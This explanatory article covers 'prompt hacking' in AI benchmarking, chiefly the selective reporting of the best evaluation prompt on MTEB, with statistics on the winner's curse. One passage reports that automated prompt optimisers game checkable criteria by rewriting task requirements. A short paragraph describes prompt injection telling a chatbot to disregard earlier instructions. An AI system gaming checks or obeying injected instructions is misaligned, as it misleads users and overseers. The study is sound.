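# Prompt hacking: reporting the best of several evaluation prompts as a benchmark score

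## Evaluation prompts, benchmark scores and what "prompt hacking" means

Prompt hacking means testing an AI model with several differently worded prompts and publishing only the best result as its benchmark score. The model and the test questions stay the same, and only the text around each question changes. Readers cannot tell from the published score how many prompts the developer tried.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, plus a rule for marking the replies. One item from a science benchmark might look like this:

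> Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
> A. Oxygen  B. Carbon dioxide  C. Nitrogen  D. Helium

A language model given only these lines might reply with a letter, a full sentence or a paragraph about chloroplasts. Testers therefore add an evaluation prompt, which is the instruction and formatting around the item. One tester might write "Answer the following question with a single letter." Another might write "Choose the correct option. Reply only with A, B, C or D." A person taking the test would treat these instructions as equivalent.

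The marking program checks the reply against the letter B and awards a point or nothing. If the benchmark has n items, and the model gets c(p) of them right under evaluation prompt p, then its score is

S(p) = c(p) / n

A leaderboard normally shows one number per model and benchmark, even though the score S depends on the prompt p. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the model gets 712 right with one wording and 734 with another. The developer then has two legitimate measurements of the same model, 71.2% and 73.4%, and publishing only the higher one may be a problem.

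When nobody goes looking for a better wording, testers use the default prompt, which comes with the benchmark or with the model.

### Embedding models and MTEB

The leaderboard at the centre of the recent discussion ranks embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, instead of writing a reply. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A search engine can compute a vector for every document in advance, compute another for the user's query, and rank the documents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

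Many of the leading embedding models also accept a short instruction along with the text. *Training with Prompts*, a documentation page for Sentence Transformers, a software library that runs such models, gives an example that puts the instruction "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" before the query "What are Pandas?". The query then has a similarity of 0.7594 to a sentence about the Python library pandas, 0.7560 to one about the giant panda, and 0.4674 to one about koalas. The top two differ by 0.0034, so a reworded instruction could swap them by moving the query's vector only slightly.

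In search tasks, the instruction usually goes on the query and not on the documents. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets one stored set of document vectors serve many tasks, with the instruction specifying which relation between query and document the model should look for. Other kinds of task have their own instructions. *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026), a model for Southeast Asian languages, uses "Retrieve semantically similar text" for judging how alike two sentences are and "Classify text into its appropriate category" for sorting them.

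MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is a public leaderboard for these models. Its current English edition has 41 datasets in seven task types, including retrieval, classification, clustering and sentence similarity, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). It has two overall scores: Mean (Task), which averages all datasets equally, and Mean (Task Type), which averages within each type and then across types. The choice of average affects how much one well-chosen prompt can raise a model's overall score. A ten-point gain on one dataset adds about 0.24 points to Mean (Task), but would add 1.4 points to Mean (Task Type) if that dataset were the only one of its type. A community project described in *MMTEB* (2025) has since extended the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

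MTEB runs each task with a single prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) says that this prompt comes from either the task or the model's contributor, and that contributors can overwrite it in the model's code. Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation with MTEB* explains that the software also picks up any prompts in the model's configuration. The person who submits a model can therefore often choose the wording of the prompt used to evaluate it.

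Prompt wordings differ a good deal. The BGE family of English models uses the search instruction from the panda example as its default for all eleven tasks that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen examined, including sorting tweets by sentiment. Qwen3-Embedding's default for the tweets is "Classify user passages." On another task, picking out Amazon reviews that describe something that did not happen ("I wish I had loved this one"), the small multilingual model KaLM scored 0.958 with the prompt "Category prediction for Amazon review counterfactual detection pair in eng:" and 0.808 with "Assign a category to this text:". Both are instructions to classify, but only the longer one specifies the kind of classification.

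How well an instruction suits the task only partly predicts its score. Myntti and colleagues gave eight embedding models 47 different instructions on ARCChallenge, a set of science questions for which the model must retrieve the right answer. Some of the instructions suited the task, some belonged to a different task such as clustering, and one was a string of random keystrokes. The suitable instructions scored higher as a group in seven of the eight models, but in all but one model, suitability explained about a tenth of the variation in scores or less. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models on this task, the random keystrokes were among the top-scoring instructions. In seven of the models, the instructions that moved the query's vector least tended to score best.

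Myntti and colleagues suspect that the test is part of the reason. Its pool of candidate texts rarely contains a wrong answer that resembles the query, so a model can do well by picking texts similar to the query and largely ignoring the instruction. If they are right, the highest-scoring wording of the instruction is not necessarily the clearest.

### The definition

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen work at Aarhus University, and Enevoldsen is also connected to the benchmark as the first author of *MMTEB*. They define prompt hacking as "the selective reporting of a single favorable prompt while remaining compliant", without changing the model's weights, training data or architecture. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that uses them.) This definition excludes training a model on the test questions and breaking the leaderboard's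 rules.

The definition covers only "selective" reporting, so a developer who tries forty wordings and publishes all forty scores is not prompt hacking. On a strict reading, trying two wordings and publishing only the better score does count, even if the gain is a fraction of a point, because the definition sets no minimum number of prompts or size of gain. The winning prompt can also be a sensible one. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen say that prompt hacking "need not be intentional", and they compare it to p-hacking, the practice in statistics of trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked.

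They describe the result separately, as prompt inflation when a score is well above what plausible prompts typically give and prompt deflation when it is well below. Inflation can arise without any hacking, because a model may be tested only with a default prompt that happens to suit it. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen generated about 40 prompts per task and found that most models' published scores were above the median score for those prompts, which is what prompt hacking would produce. But they had no record of which prompts the developers had tried, and without one, a high score doesn't show that anyone chose the prompt for its score.

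Kostiuk and Enevoldsen credit the term "prompt hacking" to Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), but the phrase does not occur in that paper. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* uses the term "benchmark hacking" and studies how contestants in machine-learning competitions divide their effort between new ideas and trial-and-error tuning. Trying prompt after prompt would be a fair example of such tuning, so the two papers share a concern. The citation may be meant for "benchmark hacking", because it also appears at the end of a sentence in which Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ask, as one of their research questions, how far prompt hacking facilitates benchmark hacking. The phrase "prompt hacking" was already in print before 2026, with other meanings.

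The practice also goes by other names. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses "benchmark hacking" for running an open benchmark in-house with various prompts and scoring set-ups until the score is favourable. It also uses the term for entering many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishing only the top one. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's definition excludes the leaderboard case because the versions are different models.

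### Other uses of the phrase

In computer security, prompt hacking usually means an attack that makes a model do what the attacker wants instead of what its operator set it up to do. For example, an attacker might type a line into a company's chatbot telling it to disregard its earlier instructions, or hide such a line in a web page that the model will read. Security writers also call this prompt injection, or jailbreaking when the aim is to get forbidden output. This meaning is unrelated to benchmark scores, but most search results for the phrase use it.

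The term has a more closely related meaning in research methods. In the opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) worry about scientists who use a language model to analyse their data. A researcher who expects interviews to show growing distrust of doctors could ask a model to summarise them, dislike the answer, and keep rewording the request until the summary shows that distrust. Kosch and Feger propose a narrower term, PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"), for doing this systematically to confirm an existing hypothesis. They advise against using language models for most data analysis.

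The procedure is nearly the same as in the benchmark case, since the researcher tries many prompts and reports one. But Kosch and Feger's researcher ends up making a false claim about patients and doctors, while a developer who hacks a benchmark makes a misleading one about a model. A benchmark also has an answer key, so every prompt gets a definite score and the developer can pick the highest-scoring one without having any opinion about what the answers should be. Research that uses models to label text partly resembles both cases, because the researcher may have human labels to check against. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of such labelling, treats the best prompt's result as an optimistic upper bound, available only to those with enough human labels to find that prompt. It uses the average over all reasonable prompts as the better guide to expected performance, and on some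 tasks the two differed by five percentage points or more.

The remaining use concerns prompt optimisers, programs that search automatically for prompts that score well. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, apply the term to optimised prompts that game the marking criteria. They worked with IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. One optimiser, TextGrad, changed a requirement of "at least 50" sentences to exactly 65. Other rewritten prompts lowered a limit of 300 words to 200, or banned words that the original task allowed. Each change makes the reply more likely to pass the check but gives the user something other than what the task specified.

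A language model acting as judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for this behaviour and 37% of those from PrefPO, the authors' own optimiser. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the comparison between the two optimisers is more reliable than either figure alone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that repeated prompt optimisation can write a scoring shortcut into instructions that people reuse on later inputs.

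Singhal and colleagues use "prompt hacking" for a flaw in the prompt itself, which anyone can see by reading "exactly 65 sentences" next to the original task. In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's sense, any problem is in what the developer left out of the report, and the prompt may be fine. Both senses can apply to one prompt, for instance when a developer runs an optimiser on a benchmark, gets a prompt full of added constraints, and publishes only that prompt's score. From here on, "prompt hacking" means the selective reporting.

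Whether that reporting misleads anyone depends on how to interpret the gap between a best-prompt score (the highest among the prompts tried) and a typical-prompt score (the mean or median over a set of plausible prompts). One view is that the best-prompt score overstates the model's performance, because people who use ordinary wordings will get something closer to the typical-prompt score. Another is that the best prompt is the right one to judge by, because a badly worded prompt hides what a model can do and a competent user would replace it. A third is that the gap reflects the grading more than the model, because the differences between prompts come mostly from marking programs rejecting correct answers that arrive in an unexpected form.

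## How choosing the best of several prompts raises a score

Trying several prompts raises the best score because some wordings suit a model better than others, and some happen to do well on the particular items in the benchmark. A developer who reports the top score benefits from both, but only the gain from better wording carries over to other items.

Luck alone can raise the best score. Suppose two prompts would each score 70% over an unlimited supply of items, but on any one benchmark each scores either 69% or 71%, with equal probability. If the two results are independent, at least one prompt scores 71% three times out of four. A developer who reports the better result therefore reports 70.5% on average, although both prompts are only 70% accurate. If the two prompts always get the same score, the second adds nothing and the average report is 70%. This example is adapted from *The Optimizer's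 Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about choosing between uncertain business options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the original example.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that selection never makes the best score too low on average. Call the prompt with the highest measured score W and the prompt with the highest true score T. By definition, W's measured score is at least as high as T's, and W's true score is no higher than T's. So measured score minus true score is at least as large for W as for T. If each prompt's score is right on average before selection, that difference averages zero for T and therefore zero or more for W.

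In prompt testing, what statisticians call the winner's curse is the part of a selected best score that comes from chance on the items used for selection. It disappears on new items. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, point out that it can occur without any training, when a researcher compares instructions for a fixed model. They add that a model set to answer deterministically will usually give the same answers to the same prompt. Another team can therefore rerun the winning prompt on the same items and match the published score exactly, including the part due to chance.

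### Separating the prompt's effect from luck

Write the score of prompt k as

x_k = m + b_k + e_k

Here m, the typical-prompt score, is the mean score over plausible prompts. The real effect of prompt k, b_k, is how far above or below m the model would score with that prompt on an unlimited supply of similar items. The last term, e_k, is how much luck on the benchmark's particular items raises or lowers the prompt's score.

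Calling an effect "real" only means that it recurs on new items marked in the same way. Suppose one wording gets the model to reply with just a letter, while another produces full sentences that the marking program rejects. The first wording has the higher b_k, even if the model could have answered the same items correctly both times.

Let s be the standard deviation of the real effects across prompts, and t the standard deviation of the luck. Calculating t starts with the ordinary standard error of an accuracy score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives this as √(A(1 − A)/n) for accuracy A on n items. For 70% accuracy on 500 items, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points.

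Most of that luck is common to all the prompts, because they are tested on the same 500 items. If the benchmark happens to contain easy questions, every prompt's score rises. This shared luck doesn't affect which prompt scores highest, and it averages zero. Wang recommends comparing models on the same questions for a similar reason, because much of the noise then cancels.

What remains depends on how closely the prompts' results agree item by item. If the correlation between them is ρ, then t is the standard error multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8,

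t = 2.05 × √0.2 ≈ 0.92 points

At a correlation of 0.8, two prompts that both score 70% will disagree on 8.4% of the items, so that on about 42 of the 500, one yields a right answer and the other a wrong one. Anyone who has the item-by-item answers can count these disagreements and estimate t directly as √(d/2n), where d is the fraction of items on which two equally accurate prompts disagree.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a more general version of this estimate for systems in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the versions that score better. In their runs, a rewrite changed the result on roughly 3% to 20% of items, so 8.4% is a plausible figure for an example. They then estimate s² by subtracting t² from the variance of the measured scores. If ten prompts have scores with a standard deviation of 1.04 points, and t is 0.92,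 then s is about √(1.04² − 0.92²), or 0.5.

### The formula

If the real effects and the luck are both normally distributed, independent of each other, and independent from one prompt to the next, their variances add, so measured scores spread around m with a standard deviation of √(s² + t²).

The highest of K independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, c_K standard deviations above the mean. Smith and Winkler list c_K as 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It grows slowly after that, reaching about 2.38 for seventy draws according to Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*. A developer who goes from ten prompts to seventy does seven times the work and raises the excess by a little over half. The best of K prompts therefore exceeds the typical-prompt score by

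c_K × √(s² + t²)

on average.

The remaining step is to divide this excess between the wording and the luck. A prompt that measures five points above typical probably has a good wording and also had good luck. How much of the five points to credit to each depends on how much each one varies. If wordings differ widely and luck is small, the wording deserves most of the credit. For normal distributions the division is exact: the expected real effect is the measured excess multiplied by

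s² / (s² + t²)

and the rest is luck. Skufca and ben-Avraham derive this for choices such as hiring, where a committee picks the candidate who did best in imperfect interviews. Hu and Tang apply the same result to rewritten instructions. The fraction is the same for every prompt, but the winner loses the most points on new items because it has the largest excess to begin with.

### A worked example

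The table gives the average result for three values of s when a model's typical-prompt score is 70% and a developer tries ten prompts on the 500-item benchmark. It also gives the results for a 5,000-item benchmark, where t falls to 0.29. All figures except the number of items are in percentage points.

| Spread of real effects (s) | Items | Reported excess over typical | Persists on new items | Vanishes |
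|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 500 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

With s = 3 and 500 items, the developer reports a gain of 1.54 × √(9 + 0.84) = 4.8 points. Of that gain, 9/9.84, or 91%, persists, which is 4.4 points. With s = 0.5, the developer reports a gain of 1.6 points, but only 23% of it persists. With s = 0, the prompts are all equally good, and the developer gains 1.4 points from luck alone.

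A reader who sees only the reported score can't distinguish the last two cases. The gains are similar, at 1.6 and 1.4 points, but the new prompt is slightly better in one case and no better in the other. The item-by-item answers for all ten prompts would help, because the reader could use them to estimate s and t separately.

Smith and Winkler's three-option example leads to the same conclusion without assuming that the real effects follow a normal distribution. They fixed the true values at −Δ, 0 and Δ, gave each estimate a random error with a standard deviation of one, and calculated how much the winner's estimate exceeded its true value on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the original figures, which were wrong because of a simulation mistake, with 0.85 when the three options are equal, 0.54 when Δ is 1, and 0.07 when Δ is 3. When one option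 is clearly better, random error rarely decides which option wins, so it inflates the winner's estimate only slightly on average.

### Why a larger benchmark doesn't solve the problem

Multiplying the number of items by ten divides t by about 3.2, and with enough items the winner's curse almost disappears. But s does not change, because the wordings still differ as much as before. With s = 3, increasing the benchmark from 500 to 5,000 items reduces the developer's advantage over a typical prompt only from 4.8 to 4.6 points. Adding more items cannot reduce it below 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6.

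When real differences between prompts are small, a larger benchmark also helps the developer find the better prompts. With s = 0.5, the reported gain falls, but the part of it that persists rises from 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Ordinary error bars can mislead here because they shrink as items are added and leave out the variation between prompt wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* describes this problem for scores from language models acting as judges. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model replies, it finds that the usual 95% intervals contain the right value less often as the data grows. The intervals narrow, but they are centred on a number that depends partly on the choice of judge and prompt.

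### Three scores for one model

In the example with s = 3 and 500 items, the same model has three scores. Its typical-prompt score is 70.0%, which is what someone should expect if they write an ordinary prompt without testing alternatives. The chosen prompt scores 74.4% on new items, which is what someone should expect if they copy it. The reported score is 74.8%, the chosen prompt's score on the items used to choose it.

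In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish which candidate looked best on the items searched from how well the search's result will perform on fresh data. They mainly aim to estimate average performance over repetitions of the whole search, because a different set of items might have led to a different winner.

The 0.4-point gap between the reported score and the score on new items is a statistical error, and it's hard to see why anyone would defend it. People disagree about the other 4.4 points, between 70.0% and 74.4%. Those who think a best-prompt score overstates the model prefer the 70.0%, while those who want to judge models at their best prompt should prefer the 74.4%. Others blame the grading and doubt that the 4.4 points come from better answers.

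With s = 0.5, the three scores would be 70.0%, 70.4% and 71.6%. Most of the gap would then be luck, which leaves much less to argue about. We would have to measure which of the two cases is closer to real benchmarks, and the answer may differ between tasks.

### How a search reverses a two-point lead

Suppose model A scores 72% with a typical prompt and model B scores 70%, on the same 500-item benchmark. A's developer uses the default prompt, which is no better or worse than typical. B's developer tries ten prompts and reports the best score.

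With s = 3, B's reported score averages 74.8%, so B goes from two points behind A to 2.8 points ahead. B would still lead on new items, scoring 74.4% with its chosen prompt against 72% for A. The published ranking depends on which developer searched. If A's developer had run the same search, A's reported score would have been about 76.8%, and A would have kept its two-point lead.

With s = 0.5, choosing the best of ten prompts gives B a reported score of 71.6% on average, which leaves it just behind. Choosing from seventy prompts raises the score to about 72.5% and puts B ahead, but this time B falls behind again on new items, where its chosen prompt scores only about 70.6%.

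These are averages, and a single default prompt may score well above or below typical. With s = 3, if both developers picked one prompt at random and reported its score, B would still come out ahead about a third of the time. A two-point lead is not very informative when rewording the prompt typically moves a score by three points.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen made a similar comparison of the six embedding models they tested. They gave one model its best prompt on each of eleven tasks, kept the default prompts for the others, and ranked all six by Borda count, which awards points for a model's position on each task. With its best prompts, the largest English BGE model rose from fifth place to third, overtaking multilingual-e5-large-instruct.

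That result combines several effects. The BGE models' default prompt did unusually badly on some tasks, so part of the rise came from replacing it with an ordinary one. Luck presumably added more, since Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used the same items to choose the best prompts and to rank the models. The rest would be the real advantage of a good wording over a typical one.

### Where the formula goes wrong

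The formula assumes that prompt effects are normally distributed, which is wrong when a few prompts are much worse than the rest. Suppose nine of ten prompts would score 71% on unlimited items and the tenth would score 61%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is exactly 3 points, as in the example above. The formula predicts a real gain of about 4.6 points from choosing the best prompt, but the true gain over the mean is one point. The bad prompt increases s without giving the developer a better prompt to choose. The median prompt scores 71%, so the gain over the median is zero.

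Hu and Tang found a similar pattern in practice. Most rewritten instructions had modest effects, but an occasional one was catastrophic. The formula's estimate of the fraction of the winner's advantage that would persist on other items was off by an average of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it tended to be too high. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal distribution reduced the average error to 0.034. An error of 0.064 is tolerable for a rough estimate, but when scores for many prompts are available, it is worth checking their distribution before relying on s.

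On very small benchmarks, chance errors in the score aren't normally distributed either. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In one of its examples, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, a model that solves all 15 gets an error bar of zero width, as if its accuracy were known exactly, and other models get bars that extend beyond the possible range of scores. Each correct answer on such a test is also worth 6.7 points, so a developer who tries a few prompts could gain a lot from one lucky answer.

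The formula also treats the K prompts as independent draws. Forty near-copies of one sentence are likely to have similar effects and to succeed on the same items, so their scores vary less than those of forty separately written prompts, and setting K = 40 would overstate the expected gain.

The calculation applies only to prompts that the developer wrote before seeing any scores. Many developers will instead look at the failures, rewrite the prompt and test it again on the same items. Later prompts then depend on luck in earlier rounds, and Hu and Tang note that their formula no longer describes the result once a system reuses items in this way.

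### Choosing lucky random seeds

Something similar to the s = 0 case happens in model training. A neural network's training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Changing the seed slightly changes the trained model and its test score. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) describes 500 training runs of an image classifier in which accuracies of about 90.5% and 91.0% were equally common, so a half-point difference between two methods could come from the seed alone.

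In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed, to test whether lucky seeds produce better models. Average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs exceeded 95%. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. Runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average by only 0.02% on the other, and the best run on the first half did no better than average on the second. For these fully trained networks, nearly all of the advantage was luck on the test images. After much shorter training, runs that scored high on one half tended to score high on the other, so some of those networks were better than others.

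Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, simulated what a researcher could do with lucky random seeds. Differentially private training adds random noise so that the trained model reveals little about any one training example, and the noise makes results vary more between seeds. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same image classifier with 500 seeds at each of four privacy levels, and with another 500 without differential privacy.

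For each setting, Bao and Bindschaedler drew ten of the 500 runs at random and kept the best three as the "proposed method". They drew three more runs at random from the same 500 as the "baseline". Both sets came from an identical procedure, so any apparent improvement was false. They repeated this 1,000 times and applied two tests. Under a common rule of thumb, the new method wins if its mean minus its standard deviation is above the baseline's mean plus its standard deviation. This rule produced a false improvement in 345 to 402 of the 1,000 comparisons, depending on the privacy level. A paired t-test, a more formal check of whether a difference is too large to be due to chance, produced one in 141 to 191, compared with the roughly 50 they would expect without seed selection.

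These false wins came from tiny differences. At the strictest privacy level, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best three of ten runs would average about one standard deviation above the rest, or roughly a quarter of a point. Because the three chosen runs all come from the top of the range, they also look unusually consistent, which helps them pass a test that compares the gain with the spread.

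Bao and Bindschaedler did not retest the selected models on new images, so some of those models may have been slightly better than average, as in Jordan's short training runs. The false claim in their simulation is about the method, since anyone who trained with it again would draw a new seed and lose the advantage. Fixing the lucky seed is not an option because differential privacy requires the noise to be unpredictable. A developer who finds a good prompt, however, can release it with the model, which preserves whatever part of its effect is real.

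## What submission rules allow, what breaks them, and how prompt hacking happens by accident

Releasing a chosen prompt along with the model is an ordinary part of submitting to MTEB. According to MTEB's *Adding a Model*, the contributor adds a description of the model to MTEB's public code, runs the benchmark, and sends the results to a second public repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers review before accepting. The scores appear on the leaderboard about a day after acceptance.

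Contributors supply the prompts at the first step, either by saving them with the published model or by writing them into its description. The documentation's example just puts "query: " before queries and "passage: " before documents. But according to MTEB's *Running the Evaluation*, a prompt can also be set for all tasks of one type, for a single task, or for only the queries in a single task. If several prompts could apply, the software uses the most specific one, according to MTEB's *Models*. A contributor to the English edition could therefore write a separate prompt for each of its 41 datasets and choose each one by its score.

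The second step runs on the contributor's computer. The software downloads the test items, scores the model and, by default, saves the result in a local folder. The contributor sees the score before deciding whether to submit it, and can change the prompt and rerun the task as often as they like. The earlier results stay on that computer, if the contributor keeps them.

The model description that contributors must provide has nearly thirty fields, including size, licence, languages, training datasets and whether the model uses instructions, but none for how many prompts the contributor tried or how the others scored. The checklist for adding a model covers whether it loads, works on a representative set of tasks and is publicly accessible, and whether the contributor has reproduced a result from the original paper, if there is one. It doesn't cover the search for a prompt. MTEB's *Submit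 Results* warns that reviewers may ask about suspicious results or possible data leakage, so a very high score could lead to questions, but a two-point gain on a few tasks probably wouldn't.

MTEB handles training data quite differently. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a "zero-shot score" that the maintainers compute from the datasets a contributor declares:

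z = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training) / (all benchmark datasets)

The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a zero-shot score of 95% on the English edition of MTEB, which corresponds to training on two of the 41 datasets. At first the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had disclosed their training data, while models whose developers had disclosed nothing stayed visible. The maintainers then replaced the filter with a more detailed display. MTEB has no comparable score for prompts.

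There is a good reason to let contributors choose their prompts: if MTEB imposed one wording on everyone, it would test some models in a way their developers never trained them for. MTEB's *Defining the Model* notes that some models need specific prompts and may perform worse without them. Chung and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced the leaderboard's self-reported scores with a central collection of verified results. The BGE models scored much lower in MTEB's runs than their developers had reported, until the maintainers added support for the text that BGE expects in front of each query.

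### Permitted choices and violations

The table compares prompt hacking with five clear violations and a permitted kind of selection, where the developer chooses among models instead of prompts.

| Practice | What the developer changes | What the published score hides | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt hacking | The wording of the prompt | The other prompts and their scores | Someone with the developer's records |
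| Training on test items | The model's weights | The test items in the training data | Someone with the training data; others can only look for indirect signs |
| Putting test answers in the prompt | The information the model receives | The answers in the prompt | Anyone who reads the full prompt |
| Altering test items | The test | The switch to a different test | Anyone who reruns the original items |
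| Reporting a false score | Only the number | The real result | Anyone who can rerun the model |
| Replacing a prompt that the benchmark fixes | The wording of the prompt | The departure from the required prompt | Anyone who reruns the model with the required prompt |
| Testing several model variants privately | The model | The other variants and their scores | The leaderboard's operator |

Prompt hacking and replacing a fixed prompt can be the same act. If a developer swaps "Classify the text" for a sentence that scores better, the change breaks the rules of a benchmark that requires "Classify the text" but complies with MTEB's rules.

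Rerunning the model exposes a false score, an altered test or a forbidden prompt, because the new score differs from the published one. It can't expose prompt hacking, because the published prompt should reproduce the published score. Testing other prompts, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen did, can show that the score is unusually high, but not whether the developer searched for a prompt that would raise it.

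Training on test items is the most familiar violation. Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured its effect in *Chasing Shadows*, a study of research on language models and computer security. When they put 20% of the test data into a model's training, its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion as they added more. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen put the gain from trying a small set of task-specific prompts at up to ten percentage points. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that staying within the rules doesn't guarantee a smaller distortion.

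MTEB handles even training on test items partly through disclosure. The instructions for the training-data field give the example of a model trained on the test set of ArguAna, one of the benchmark's datasets, and tell the contributor to list it. Readers can then take that training into account when they interpret the score. If the contributor leaves the field empty, the model's zero-shot status is "unknown", but submitting a list that omits ArguAna would be a false report.

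An answer key in a prompt is easy to recognise, but a prompt can also pass on information from the test less obviously. A developer might read through a model's mistakes on a benchmark of bank customers' messages and add "Treat lost cards and stolen cards as different topics." That sentence contains no answers, and a real bank might well use it, but it passes on some information from the test because the developer wrote it after seeing which items the model got wrong. A reader couldn't tell this from the prompt alone.

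### Choosing among models on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena the public writes the prompts, so developers can't choose the wording, but they can choose which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased variants privately and publish the score of only one. The paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

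As with prompts, if 27 variants were equally good and their ratings differed only by chance, the highest rating would be about two standard deviations too high on average. How much of that excess reaches the public leaderboard depends on whether the published rating includes votes from the private test. New votes on the chosen variant would remove the excess over time.

Any MTEB contributor can try as many prompts as they like. On Chatbot Arena, however, Singh and colleagues say that only a handful of companies benefited from private testing, and that the other developers were unknowingly competing against the best of many variants.

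### How it happens by accident

A team can prompt hack without anyone deciding to test a long list of wordings. In an invented example, a team is preparing an embedding model for release in spring 2026, and one of its benchmark tasks is to sort messages from bank customers by topic.

- 2 March: The team runs the task with the default prompt, "Classify the text". The model scores 74.1%, and last year's version scored 75.0%. An engineer suspects the prompt, because it doesn't mention banking.
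- 5 March: She changes it to "Identify the topic of this bank customer's message". The score rises to 74.8%, which is still below last year's.
- 11 March: She reads the errors and finds that the model confuses several similar complaints. "Identify the specific problem this bank customer reports" scores 74.3%, so she goes back to the previous wording.
- 19 March: A colleague who is tidying the configuration file changes "Identify" to "Classify", to match the other tasks, and reruns the benchmark. The score is 75.6%. The team is pleased and moves on.
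- 20 April: Someone else writes the release paper. He copies the prompt from the configuration file and the score from the latest results.

A team that tries four prompts and reports only the best score is prompt hacking, even if it follows the submission rules and its paper reports that prompt and score correctly. Whoever writes the paper may not know that the team tried the other three.

Each change had a sensible reason, and checking the prompt after a low score is often the right thing to do, as the BGE case shows. The bias comes from the team changing the prompt until it got a satisfying score, then stopping. If the default prompt had scored 75.6% on 2 March, nobody would have looked for a better one.

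Stopping this way can have a large effect even if all the wordings are equally good. In the earlier example with 500 items, luck gave each prompt's score a standard deviation of 0.92 points, so a single wording has about a 14% chance of scoring at least one point too high. If the luck is independent from one wording to the next, a team that needs that extra point and is willing to try up to ten wordings has a more than 75% chance of getting it.

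Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare prompt hacking to p-hacking, citing *False-Positive Psychology* by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), the paper that made psychologists take p-hacking seriously. When there is no real effect, a statistical test at the usual threshold gives a false positive one time in twenty. A researcher who can choose among ten independent analyses has a 40% chance of getting at least one. Simmons and his colleagues demonstrated the problem with a real experiment in which listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make students about a year and a half younger. They had measured many things, checked the results as participants came in, and reported only the analysis that worked.

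In both cases, the reader sees one result and assumes it was the only one. The comparison is imperfect because listening to the Beatles can't make anyone younger, while a selected prompt may really be better than the others.

Gelman and Loken, whom Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also cite, go further in *The Statistical Crisis in Science*. They argue that researchers can inflate their results even if they run only one analysis, because they might have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. The engineer who read the errors on 11 March was in a similar position. She wrote only one new prompt that day, but she based it on the items the model got wrong, and different items might have led her to a different prompt. Her prompt failed, but if it had worked, reporting that she had tried three prompts would have understated how closely the winner was fitted to the test.

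Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine methodological pitfalls, including leaked test data and sensitivity to prompt wording. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and more than a fifth had the problem with prompt wording. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Evertz and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the problems went unrecognised, though some authors may have noticed a problem and left it out. They stress that pitfalls occur in careful research too. They didn't count how often anyone selected a prompt by its score.

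### Can a reader tell from the prompt?

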